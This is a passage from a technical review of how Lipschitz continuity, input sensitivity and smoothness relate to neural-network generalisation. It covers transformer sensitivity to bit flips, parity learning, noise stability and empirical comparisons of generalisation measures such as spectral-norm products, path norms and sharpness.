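Bubeck and Sellke's main theorem applies to models with real-valued outputs and squared error. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend it to classifiers. They replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted class, because this distance doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's scores.

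They prove that if a classifier's training error is lower than the best true error rate available in its model class, its class stability in high dimensions is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)), the reciprocal of Bubeck and Sellke's expression. For the same 50,000 images and inputs of length 1, the bound is about 0.018 with 50,000 parameters and 0.26 with 10 million, again ignoring constants. A classifier that fits its data this closely therefore needs about nd parameters to keep its class stability above a fixed value.

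The theorem covers finite sets of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of their number. Networks with low-precision weights are a natural example, and their outputs may be discontinuous. For infinite sets, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar result with a different measure, based on the margin between class scores after correcting for their scale. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures increased with width and tracked test accuracy. As in the original theorem, the proofs do not involve the training method, so they do not explain why wider networks became more stable.

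### Reading the slope from the path of the weights

The movement of a network's weights during training contains information about the network's slope with respect to its input. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, study this through the first layer's biases. Changing these biases affects the rest of the network in the same way as changing the input. Ma and Ying's gradient inequality is based on the same relation.

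Suppose SGD trains a single-output network on one example at a time. Each step moves the first-layer biases by the step size, times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, times the gradient of the output with respect to the biases. Dividing the length of this movement by the step size and the magnitude of the loss derivative gives a normalised movement, which equals the length of the bias gradient. Multiplying the bias gradient by the first layer's weight matrix gives the input gradient, whose length is the network's slope at the training example. The slope is therefore at least the normalised movement times the matrix's smallest stretching factor, and at most the normalised movement times its largest.

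For example, suppose the step size is 0.1, the prediction error is 0.5 under squared loss, and the biases move by 0.2. The normalised movement is then 0.2/(0.1 × 0.5) = 4. If the first layer stretches every input by a factor between 0.5 and 2, the slope at that example is between 2 and 8. Adding up the steps gives the main theorem of Loukas and colleagues, which links the normalised length of the biases' path to the network's slopes at the training examples during training.

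The relation also implies that a steep network's biases keep moving noticeably from step to step unless its errors are very small. If the normalised movements stay small late in training, the slopes at the training points must be small too. Unlike the spectral-norm product, this bound does not depend on depth. Loukas and colleagues also prove that slow, steady movement of the biases limits the slope in some regions without any training points.

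Under squared loss, when a network keeps a low slope throughout training, its biases also stay closer to their initial values. This fits the width experiments of Gamba and colleagues (2023), who found that the distance between initial and final weights peaked at the interpolation threshold for almost every layer. They suggest that large networks stay smooth because they can fit the data with only small changes to their weights.

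The theorem supports only part of that explanation. A low slope limits how far the biases can travel, but biases that end close to where they started do not guarantee a low slope, because they may have travelled a long way and come back. The limit on distance also becomes very loose if the first layer barely responds to some direction of the input, since its smallest stretching factor is then close to zero.

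## Transformers and sensitivity to single-token changes

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so the smallest possible change replaces one token with another. The input Jacobian describes the effect of much smaller changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Researchers who study transformers, the architecture behind most language models, therefore often count how many single-token changes alter the output.

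A further problem is that, as Luo notes, standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs, although some researchers modify transformers to cap it. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, and the weights depend on products of pairs of vectors. Suppose three tokens have the values x, a and −a, and each weight is proportional to the exponential of the product of the two tokens' values. At x = 0, the output for the first token has a slope of (2a² + 1)/3 with respect to x. This slope is 67 for a = 10 and about 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases. A real vocabulary is finite, which keeps the inputs bounded, but the constant then depends on how far apart the token vectors are after training.

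### Counting single-bit flips

Most of this research uses strings of bits as a simplified form of text. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of bits whose flip would change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all possible strings. For 101 bits, an odd number that avoids ties, some standard functions have these values:

| Function of 101 bits | Average sensitivity |
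|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 |
| Majority (are there more ones than zeros?) | about 8 |
| A typical random function | about 50 |
| Parity (is the number of ones even?) | 101 |

For the majority function on 101-bit strings, flipping a single bit can change the result only if the string has 50 or 51 ones, which is true of 15.8% of strings. In those strings, flipping any of the 51 bits on the winning side changes the result. Averaged over all strings, the number of bits whose flip changes the result is therefore 0.158 × 51, or about 8.

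If distance is the number of flipped bits, all four functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, because the largest change one flip can make to the output is 1. Average sensitivity distinguishes them because it adds up the effects of all single-bit flips and averages the total over inputs, much as geometric complexity does for continuous inputs.

Average sensitivity is also related to frequency. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities of subsets of those bits, and parities of larger subsets correspond to higher frequencies. For outputs of +1 and −1, average sensitivity is the average size of these subsets, weighted by their squared coefficients. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, therefore describe a preference for low sensitivity as an analogue of spectral bias.

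### Transformers and LSTMs on the same data

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads tokens one at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. They first drew random weights for 75 to 1,000 networks per configuration and estimated each network's sensitivity, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to have very low sensitivity. With the smaller initial weights typical in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity and differed only modestly.

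Parity shows the contrast most clearly. About one in 30,000 of ten million small random LSTMs computed it, while none of ten million random transformers did. Parity is one of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, functions of five bits, so the LSTM rate is roughly 140,000 times what a uniform choice among those functions would give.

The researchers then trained both architectures on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until they fitted every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than LSTMs of similar size. The training set held only 1,000 of about a trillion possible strings, so very probably no two were one bit flip apart, and the labels did not directly determine whether a flip should change the output. However, the comparison covers only two architectures and does not show how much of the transformers' preference for low sensitivity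 comes from the optimiser.

LSTMs generalised well on the parity of all 40 bits, whereas transformers struggled even to fit the training data. On the parity of four fixed bits out of the 40, a function with an average sensitivity of only 4, transformers generalised well from 30,000 examples. LSTMs fitted those examples perfectly but stayed near 50% accuracy on new ones. Transformers still learned the four-bit rule when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

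In another experiment, the first bit of each string determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. LSTMs learned the full parity but did no better than chance on the sparse one, while transformers learned the sparse parity and were at chance on the full one. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that a preference for low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parity. A network still has to find the four relevant bits, and transformers failed to find them with only 1,000 examples.

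### Parity requires finely tuned weights

In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed by hand a transformer that computes parity, but found that training did not reach such a solution. Hahn and Rofin explain this by proving that, for long strings, any transformer that computes parity stops working after a tiny random change to its weights.

Attention averages over all n tokens, so flipping one input bit typically changes the average by an amount proportional to 1/n. If the later steps amplify this change by at most a fixed factor, its effect on the output shrinks to zero as the input gets longer. For parity, however, every flip must reverse the answer. Layer normalisation can amplify the change enough, because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which magnifies small differences when the entries are almost equal.

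Hahn and Rofin prove that sensitive functions need large weights or strong amplification:

C · mean(B²) ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n

Here S is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads per layer, and B is the product of the largest amplification factors in each layer. C grows exponentially with the size of the weights. For parity, S equals n, so the right-hand side grows roughly as √n. For majority, S grows only as √n, so the bound does not require more amplification for longer strings.

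Strong amplification is fragile because it requires the entries of some vector to be almost equal. A small random change to the weights usually moves them apart, and the network then loses most of its sensitivity. For outputs of +1 and −1, Hahn and Rofin show that even a tiny random change to the weights alters the output by a mean squared amount of at least about S/n once the strings are long enough. For parity this bound is close to 1, which is the error from replacing every answer with 0. For copying one bit, S/n tends to zero, so the theorem does not rule out a flat minimum.

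The result resembles Ma and Ying's inequality, in which strong dependence on the input implies strong dependence on the weights. So if training cannot settle in sharp minima, it should avoid sensitive functions. But the theorem describes the loss surface, not the path of training. It also covers only encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, whereas in most large language models each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

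Experiments on short strings agree with the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The sharpness of the solutions for parity increased steadily with length. For majority and copying, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased.

They also generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The transformers learned functions that were less sensitive than the original ones. They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, labelled by either the original function or the learned one, and found flatter minima for the learned, less sensitive functions. This links the bias toward less sensitive functions to flatness, but does not prove that flatness causes it.

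### Even copying one bit fails eventually

Average sensitivity can hide a difficulty that appears only on very long strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies how sensitivity varies across individual strings.

Layer normalisation usually adds a small positive constant to the variance before dividing, which limits the amplification. Kövér and colleagues prove that, if every answer must exceed a fixed margin, a transformer that does this cannot compute any non-constant function on sufficiently long strings.

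Without the constant, amplification has no limit, but random weights still have a strong bias. If a network with random weights is wide enough relative to its depth, then with probability 1, every sufficiently large input length has strings on which no single bit flip matters. Copying the first bit requires one flip to matter on every string, so such a network almost surely fails at this task for long enough inputs, even though the task has an average sensitivity of only 1.

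However, transformers in the experiments reliably learned to copy the first bit of moderately long strings. The theorem may apply only to strings much longer than those used in practice, so it cannot by itself explain why transformers struggle with the parity of 40 bits.

### Splitting parity into steps

Intermediate steps make parity much easier. A network can read the bits in order and, after each one, output the parity of the bits so far. Each output depends only on the previous output and the current bit, so every step has a sensitivity of 2 regardless of the string's length. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity per step also stays bounded for any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input in order and has a fixed number of internal states.

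The researchers trained a transformer to write out these running parities. Sharpness stayed low and rose little with length, even at around 300 bits. Language models that write out their reasoning could split up other sensitive problems in the same way. In this experiment, though, they chose the steps and trained the network to produce them.

### Learning from noisy bits

Low sensitivity protects a trained network against noise in its inputs. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the output of a function with average sensitivity S changes with probability at most pS. With 1% noise, this bound is 1% for copying one bit and about 8% for the majority of 101 bits. For the parity of the same 101 bits, the bound exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

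Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied noise in the training inputs instead. They computed each label from a clean string and then flipped some of the string's bits. They asked whether a network trained on these noisy strings would learn the original function and so label clean strings correctly.

However, the best predictor for noisy strings may differ from the true function. Suppose the true function returns 1 only for the string 111, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. When the network receives 111, the original string was also 111 with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, so the best guess is 0. The best guess is also 0 for every other string. The best predictor is therefore constant and has a sensitivity of 0, while the true function has an average sensitivity of 0.75.

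Peters and colleagues prove that noise has a similar effect on random functions of many bits. The average sensitivity of the best predictor is approximately

(n/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²))

For p = 0.2, the best predictor has an average sensitivity of about 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the random functions themselves. This reduction holds only on average, and for some functions noise makes the best predictor more sensitive.

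Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the function itself is the best predictor for noisy strings. Transformers learned both from noisy data when only a few bits were relevant. The median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at learning the majority of five relevant bits out of 20 or 40 at modest noise levels. Testing only these standard functions would therefore make transformers look more robust than they are.

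On 3,200 random functions that each depend on a few bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings. They learned the true function only when it was nearly the same as the best predictor for noisy data. A simplicity bias isn't needed to explain their failure on the other functions, since any method that minimises error on noisy data will approach that predictor.

To isolate the effect of simplicity, Peters and colleagues looked for a function that predicts noisy labels almost as well as a less sensitive alternative. The true function they chose depends on eight bits and returns 1 if exactly three or four of them are ones. At 20% noise, the best predictor is the alternative, which also returns 1 when there are two ones. Direct calculation gives average sensitivities of 3.5 for the true function and 2.6 for the alternative, while their accuracies on noisy strings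 differ by only about 0.4 percentage points.

Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. LSTMs also failed to learn the true function, but they did so by memorising the noisy training data. The researchers then added a term to the transformers' loss that rewarded sensitivity, although the paper's abstract describes it as a penalty on sensitive solutions. When the term's strength was carefully chosen, it led transformers to the true function. This is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity contributed to the failure, though the less sensitive function was also slightly more accurate on the noisy data.

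The same remedy did not work for the majority of four bits out of 30, where the best noisy predictor was much more accurate than the true function. The problem also occurs mainly with heavy noise, since the true function was usually still the best predictor below a flip rate of about 10%. Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in training text could make it harder for language models to learn exact rules such as arithmetic, but they tested only bit strings.

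### From bit strings to text

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They measured sensitivity by replacing each word with random words from the vocabulary and recording how the prediction changed. Sensitivity increased during training in both architectures, as it had on bit strings. But the main difference between the two on bit strings, that transformers ended up less sensitive than LSTMs, did not appear on the reviews.

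There is more evidence that transformers learn simpler structure first. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) built copies of a natural-language dataset that kept only interactions among at most a chosen number of tokens. Transformers learned interactions among few tokens first, and the error from these levelled off while the networks were still learning interactions among more tokens.

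Learned token vectors may weaken the link between simplicity and sensitivity in language models. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, suggest that transformers may owe some of their flexibility to these vectors. A network can be a simple function of its token vectors while training arranges those vectors in a complicated way. Two similar words can then have vectors that are far apart. Bit strings leave much less room for this because they have only two tokens.

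*Simplicity bias of transformers to learn low sensitivity functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extended average sensitivity to inputs other than bits. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues also showed that this measure can track progress in grokking, where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after fitting its training data. Peters and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that transformers' low sensitivity makes them robust to noisy inputs. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) also reports a finding that, for non-Boolean functions, lower sensitivity goes with better robustness and flatter minima.

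### Changing every token at once

Haris and colleagues propose replacing average sensitivity with noise stability, which perturbs all the inputs together. For inputs X drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the noisy copy is Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is independent Gaussian noise. Noise stability is the average of f(X)f(Y). The definition also works for bits whose correlation with their noisy copies is ρ. The parity of k bits then has stability ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.5, stability is 0.5 for copying one bit and about 0.06 for the parity of four.

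They made the change because average sensitivity is hard to extend to real-valued inputs and does not explain why language models depend mainly on a few tokens. They measured how strongly the outputs of three pretrained language models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma) responded to small changes in each of 256 token vectors. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, whereas a theorem based on average sensitivity gives an upper bound of 1,024 such tokens.

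This comparison counts less against average sensitivity than it appears to, because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total influence. But if five or more do, they account for at least half of it. The models therefore depend heavily on a few tokens, most of all the first and last.

Noise stability also gives a tighter upper limit than average sensitivity on how much of a model's output comes from interactions among many tokens. For interactions among about 15 or more tokens in RoBERTa, the estimated limit was 0.19 with average sensitivity and 0.02 with noise stability. The researchers did not measure the true share.

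Haris and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalises changes in the model's output probabilities when tokens are randomly replaced. With this term, the network learning addition modulo 113 generalised after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. They report a speed-up of about 35% for sparse parity with noisy labels. In a next-word prediction test, the model reached 70% accuracy within 1,000 steps instead of 4,000.

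It is unclear whether stability itself caused these gains. The added term multiplies each option's probabilities before and after replacement and sums the products, so it rewards confidence as well as stability. With two options, a model that always gives each probability 0.5 is perfectly stable but scores only 0.5, while one that always gives the same option probability 1 scores 1.

In ordinary training on noisy sparse parity, stability fell before the network began to generalise, because the target function is unstable. Rewarding stability therefore works against part of what the network has to learn, yet it made training faster. The next-word test used a four-layer transformer, 1,000 training sequences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 500. No one has yet shown a similar speed-up in a large language model.

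## Do Lipschitz-based measures predict which network generalises better?

Novak and colleagues found that image classifiers with smaller input Jacobians tend to generalise better. Most attempts to predict generalisation from the Lipschitz constant have used a different measure, the spectral-norm product, because Bartlett and colleagues used it to bound a network's error on new data.

### The spectral margin bound

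The theorem applies to networks whose activations never stretch a difference, such as ReLU. Let n be the number of training examples and γ any positive margin. With high probability, the error rate on new data is at most

(share of training examples with a margin of γ or less) + C · ‖X‖R / (γn)

plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs, so it equals √n if every input has length 1. R is the spectral complexity of a network with L layers:

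R = (s₁s₂⋯s_L) · ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2)

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of its neurons' weight vectors. The first factor is the product of the spectral norms. The second depends on how many directions the layers use. If a layer has only one neuron with non-zero weights, its ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is 1. If a layer rotates a vector of h numbers without stretching it, every weight vector has length 1 and the ratio is h. With L such layers, the second factor is L^(3/2)·h, so width and depth still matter although they do not appear explicitly in the formula. For residual networks, bᵢ can measure the distance from the identity matrix instead of from zero.

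The proof shows why the product divided by the margin measures complexity. It replaces the infinitely many networks with a finite list, much as zigzag paths replaced Lipschitz curves in the counting argument. Rounding a layer's weights causes a small error, which the later layers can multiply by at most the product of their spectral norms. The rounding is harmless if the final error stays below the margin. A small product or a large margin therefore allows coarser rounding and a shorter list, and choosing from a shorter list takes fewer examples.

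Bartlett and colleagues used the formula to compare datasets, dividing each training example's margin by ‖X‖R/n. With the same AlexNet-type architecture, these normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Random labels made them smaller on both datasets. The margins on CIFAR-100 were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though training on CIFAR-100's true labels lets a network classify new images better than chance and training on random labels does not. The measure therefore reflects the difficulty of the data only roughly.

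The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for most practical networks, because the product of spectral norms can exceed the steepest measured slope by some 40 orders of magnitude. It could still rank networks correctly by how well they generalise, and later studies tested whether it does.

### Ranking ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared about 40 measures on convolutional networks. They trained a network with every combination of three values for each of seven training and architecture settings, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, so that a measure could not do well just by reflecting how closely each network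 had fitted its data.

The researchers scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A pair of networks is in the right order if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 at chance level, and −1 if every pair is in the wrong order. A τ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order.

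A measure can get a good τ merely by tracking one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would reach 0.362. For each setting, they therefore also computed τ within every group of three networks that differed only in that setting, and averaged the results. The mean over all seven settings is a second score, Ψ, on which the depth-only measure gets just 0.11.

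| Setting varied | Spectral-norm product over margin | Path norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.78 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | −0.70 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Depth | −0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | −0.15 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Mean of the seven (Ψ) | −0.46 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| All pairs (τ) | −0.57 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

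The product of spectral norms divided by the margin put nearly 80% of all pairs of networks in the wrong order. A version of the full bound for convolutional networks did about as badly, with a Ψ of −0.43.

Depth explains part of this failure. The product usually grows with every added layer, but the deeper networks in this study generalised better. Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for depth by taking the L-th root of the squared ratio and multiplying by L. This reversed the sign of the correlation for depth, but the other six correlations stayed negative and Ψ only rose to −0.20. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and higher learning rates both narrowed the generalisation gap but increased the product.

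These results do not contradict the theorem, since an upper limit on the error can rise while the error itself falls. They are also compatible with Bartlett and colleagues' experiments, which changed the data and kept the training method fixed, whereas Jiang and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the training method. The spectral measure can apparently be used to distinguish easy datasets from hard ones, but not good training methods from bad ones.

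The path norm is also computed from the weights. One multiplies together the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, then adds up the products. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves this sum unchanged. The path norm correlated positively with the gap for every setting, but only the correlation for depth was strong.

Sharpness did best, with a Ψ of 0.52. This version measures how large a relative change in the weights, in the most harmful direction, is needed to push a network's training error above 10%. For comparison, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the networks' true generalisation gaps and ranked the networks by the results, which gave a Ψ of 0.49.

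### Judging a measure by its worst case

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) object to averaging a measure's score over settings. A measure that is always right in nine groups of experiments and always wrong in the tenth has an average correlation of 0.8, which hides its complete failure in the tenth group. They argue that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest part, so they scored each measure by its worst group.

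One study trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes. It then tested how well 24 measures predicted which network in a pair had the larger generalisation error, using more than 1.6 million pairs. No measure did better than a coin flip on its worst group of pairs, and each measure was wrong every time for at least one change of settings.

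Most of the measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth. Measures based on the size of the weights did better than the others when the learning rate changed, though this may depend on how one measures size. In Jiang and colleagues' tables, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms had a correlation of 0.54 for changes in learning rate, while the product of spectral norms had −0.72.

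A measure fails this test if it predicts poorly in even one group, so the test can reject a measure that is useful in most situations. Dziugaite and colleagues call their result a beginning of the evaluation. But the result does show that none of the 24 measures predicts generalisation in every situation.

They use a support vector machine to explain how a measure can predict error without causing it. This method separates two classes with a flat boundary, using the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Its error is provably at most proportional to the length of the weight vector. Yet doubling the weights after training doubles this bound without changing any prediction. The length is informative only because training fitted it to the data.

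### Same test error, very different path norm

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found the same weakness in the path norm of a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 10⁵ for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as they added data. When they switched to Adam at the same learning rate, it dropped to around 10⁻¹ and no longer fell steadily with more data. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought it back to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. These optimiser changes barely affected test error. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the problem.

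The path norm can also keep changing after the network has fitted all its training data. It slowly declined under SGD but rose under Adam. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis randomised a growing share of the labels. As that share grew, the path norm rose at one Adam learning rate and fell at another that differed by a factor of ten.

They also computed an instability score for each measure, which is how much the measure varies among networks with nearly the same test error. Path norms and spectral distances were highly unstable, while the number of parameters was stable. Stability alone does not make a measure a good predictor of generalisation, because the number of parameters is the same for every network of a given architecture, however well it generalises.

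The theoretical argument concerns networks with normalisation layers. If such a layer follows a weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by ten doesn't change the network's output, because the normalisation divides the factor out. The gradient with respect to the larger weights is ten times smaller. If the learning rate is a hundred times larger, each step therefore moves these weights ten times as far, and the network computes the same function as the original throughout training.

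Weight decay allows this freedom to be used throughout training. It shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. If a second run leaves out the shrinking and raises the learning rate exponentially instead, its network still computes the same function as the first at every step. With plain SGD, and a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005 in the first run, the weights in the second would be about 148 times larger after 100,000 steps. Zhang and Louis prove a more general version, in which the second run also has a weight decay that changes over time. Any measure that grows with the raw weights would give different values for the two runs, although their predictions are identical.

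This argument does not apply to the Lipschitz constant itself, which depends only on the function. It also cannot explain why the spectral-norm product failed in Jiang and colleagues' study, because they merged each normalisation layer into the preceding weights before measuring, which cancels the extra factor.

### A bound based on random networks

Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that uses the prior over functions. Let P be the probability that random weights fit all n training labels. A function with error ε fits all n examples with a probability of about e^(−εn), by the reasoning that Mingard and colleagues used. If P is much larger than this, functions with errors above ε can account for only a small part of P, so random weights that fit the training labels must typically have an error below ε. The bound on the error is therefore roughly ln(1/P)/n. For 10,000 examples and P = e⁻⁵⁰⁰, it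 is 5%. For 10,000 random labels in two classes, P is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is 69%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from guessing.

Zhang and Louis estimated P with a Gaussian process. The bound correctly ranked two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, and it followed the fall in error as training sets grew. By contrast, a common measure based on the size of the weights and their tolerance to noise gave nearly the same values for all three datasets.

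However, P depends only on the architecture and the data. The bound therefore predicts how hard a dataset is for an architecture, but it is identical for two networks that share both, even if one optimiser found a much better solution than the other. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this limitation, and also that the Gaussian process leaves out feature learning, the way training reshapes a network's internal representations.

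### Is the fault in the weights or in smoothness?

One possible reply to these negative results is that they condemn loose estimates from the weights, while smoothness measured at the data may still predict generalisation. Some evidence on this is in the appendix of Jiang and colleagues' paper, which lists correlations for an "input grad norm". The paper does not define it, but the name suggests the average length of a gradient with respect to the input. These were its correlations with the generalisation gap in three sets of networks:

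| Setting varied | CIFAR-10, loss 0.01 | CIFAR-10, loss 0.1 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Dropout | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Depth | 0.62 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Optimiser | 0.09 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Weight decay | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Width | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the seven (Ψ) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The mean is positive in all three sets, whereas the mean for the spectral-norm product over the margin is −0.35 or lower in each. This supports the reply. The comparison is also cleaner than Novak and colleagues' in one respect, because all the networks in a set stopped at about the same training loss and so were about equally confident on their training images.

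But the input gradient was not a reliable predictor. For networks trained to a loss of 0.1, it barely predicted how batch size, weight decay and width affected generalisation, and it predicted the wrong direction for learning rate. Dherin and colleagues had found that larger learning rates lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy, but they trained for much longer after the network had fitted its data. The path norm, which uses only the weights, had a higher Ψ than the input gradient in two of the three sets. So the reply is right about the spectral-norm product, but replacing it with a slope measured at the data gives only a modest predictor.

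### Measuring how much a function bends

A recent measure looks at the shape of the function near the data instead of its slope. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, blend one training image gradually into another and record the network's output along the way. They then approximate this curve by a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, standard curves that oscillate more often as their degree rises. If cₖ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree k, the effective degree is

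|c₁| + 2|c₂| + 3|c₃| + …

averaged over many pairs of images. A normalised version divides this by the sum of all the |cₖ|.

The normalised version measures bending rather than steepness, much like the area that Gamba and colleagues used. For a straight line, only c₁ and the constant term c₀ can be non-zero. Making a line that passes through zero at the midpoint ten times steeper multiplies its unnormalised effective degree by ten, but the normalised version stays at 1.

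Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Effective degree correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than either of two versions of sharpness did, and the length of the weight vector correlated negatively. The results for a small vision transformer were similar. For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective degree still correlated positively with the gap, but both versions of sharpness correlated negatively. Sharpness had been the best measure in Jiang and colleagues' study, so this reversal is the kind of failure Dziugaite and colleagues warned about.

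Effective degree also tracked a network's progress as it learned division modulo 97. It rose while the network memorised its examples, peaked around the time the validation loss dropped, and then declined. Sharpness and the length of the weight vector gave no comparable signal.

Penalising effective degree during training raised the test accuracy of the small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%, whereas penalising the input Jacobian left it at 87.8%. The gain disappeared when the researchers computed effective degree between images of random noise, which suggests that it depends on the network's behaviour near real images.

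These results are promising, but the tests were easier than the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues did not vary depth, width or dropout within an architecture, and they did not apply Dziugaite and colleagues' worst-case test. They reported the best result among several variants of their measure, and did the same for sharpness across several sizes of perturbation. They did not compare their measure with any Lipschitz measure, so the study does not show whether bending predicts the gap better than slope does.

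### Bounds that cover every network at once

Even a good measure of smoothness might not lead to a useful bound. *Explaining generalization in deep learning (2021)* reports that bounds of the type Bartlett and colleagues proved can fail to reflect that generalisation improves with more training data. For inputs of length 1, their bound is proportional to R/(γ√n), so it gets worse with more data if R/γ grows faster than √n.

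The slope at the data may grow more slowly. In Khromov and Singh's experiment with larger training sets, the largest Jacobian norm rose about fourfold while √n rose 6.3-fold. But the theorem requires the spectral norms, and the measured slope cannot simply replace them.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) criticise the whole uniform convergence approach, which bounds the largest difference between training error and true error across a set of classifiers. They argue that such a bound can be uninformative even when the set contains only classifiers that the training method produces, and all of these generalise well.

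A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the first input is 0.1 times the label, which is +1 or −1, and the other million inputs are random noise that forms a vector of length about 1. After one step of gradient descent from zero on 50 examples, the weights are proportional to the sum of the example vectors, each multiplied by its label. On a new example, the first input moves the score 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 in the correct direction. The noise changes the score by only about 0.007, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

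Suppose the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example. In the original examples, the noise matched its own copy in the weights and added about 1 to the score in the correct direction. After the reversal it subtracts about 1, the total becomes −0.5, and the classifier gets all 50 examples wrong. The reversed set is as likely to be drawn as the original, so for practically any training set there is a classifier that fails on all of it but is almost perfect on new data, namely the one trained on the reversed set. The largest difference between error on the training set and error on new data is therefore close to 1, and the bound gives no useful guarantee for a method that works almost perfectly.

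The argument limits what uniform convergence can prove, but it does not rule out smoothness as a predictor or a cause of generalisation. A measure could rank networks correctly even if every uniform bound based on it were uninformative. The example also does not show that photographs behave like a weak signal in a million noisy inputs. It applies to two-sided bounds on the difference, since the classifier does worse on the reversed set than on new data. It leaves open other kinds of proof, such as those based on how much a trained network changes when one training example is replaced.

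## What happens when a small Lipschitz constant is enforced

Studies that rank trained networks can only show that a measure rises and falls with the generalisation gap. Researchers can test for a cause by limiting the Lipschitz constant during training and measuring the effect on accuracy, the gap and robustness, which is how well predictions withstand small input changes chosen to cause errors. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sorts methods for limiting the constant into five families, which act on weights, gradients, activations, class margins or the architecture.

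### Penalties and caps on each layer

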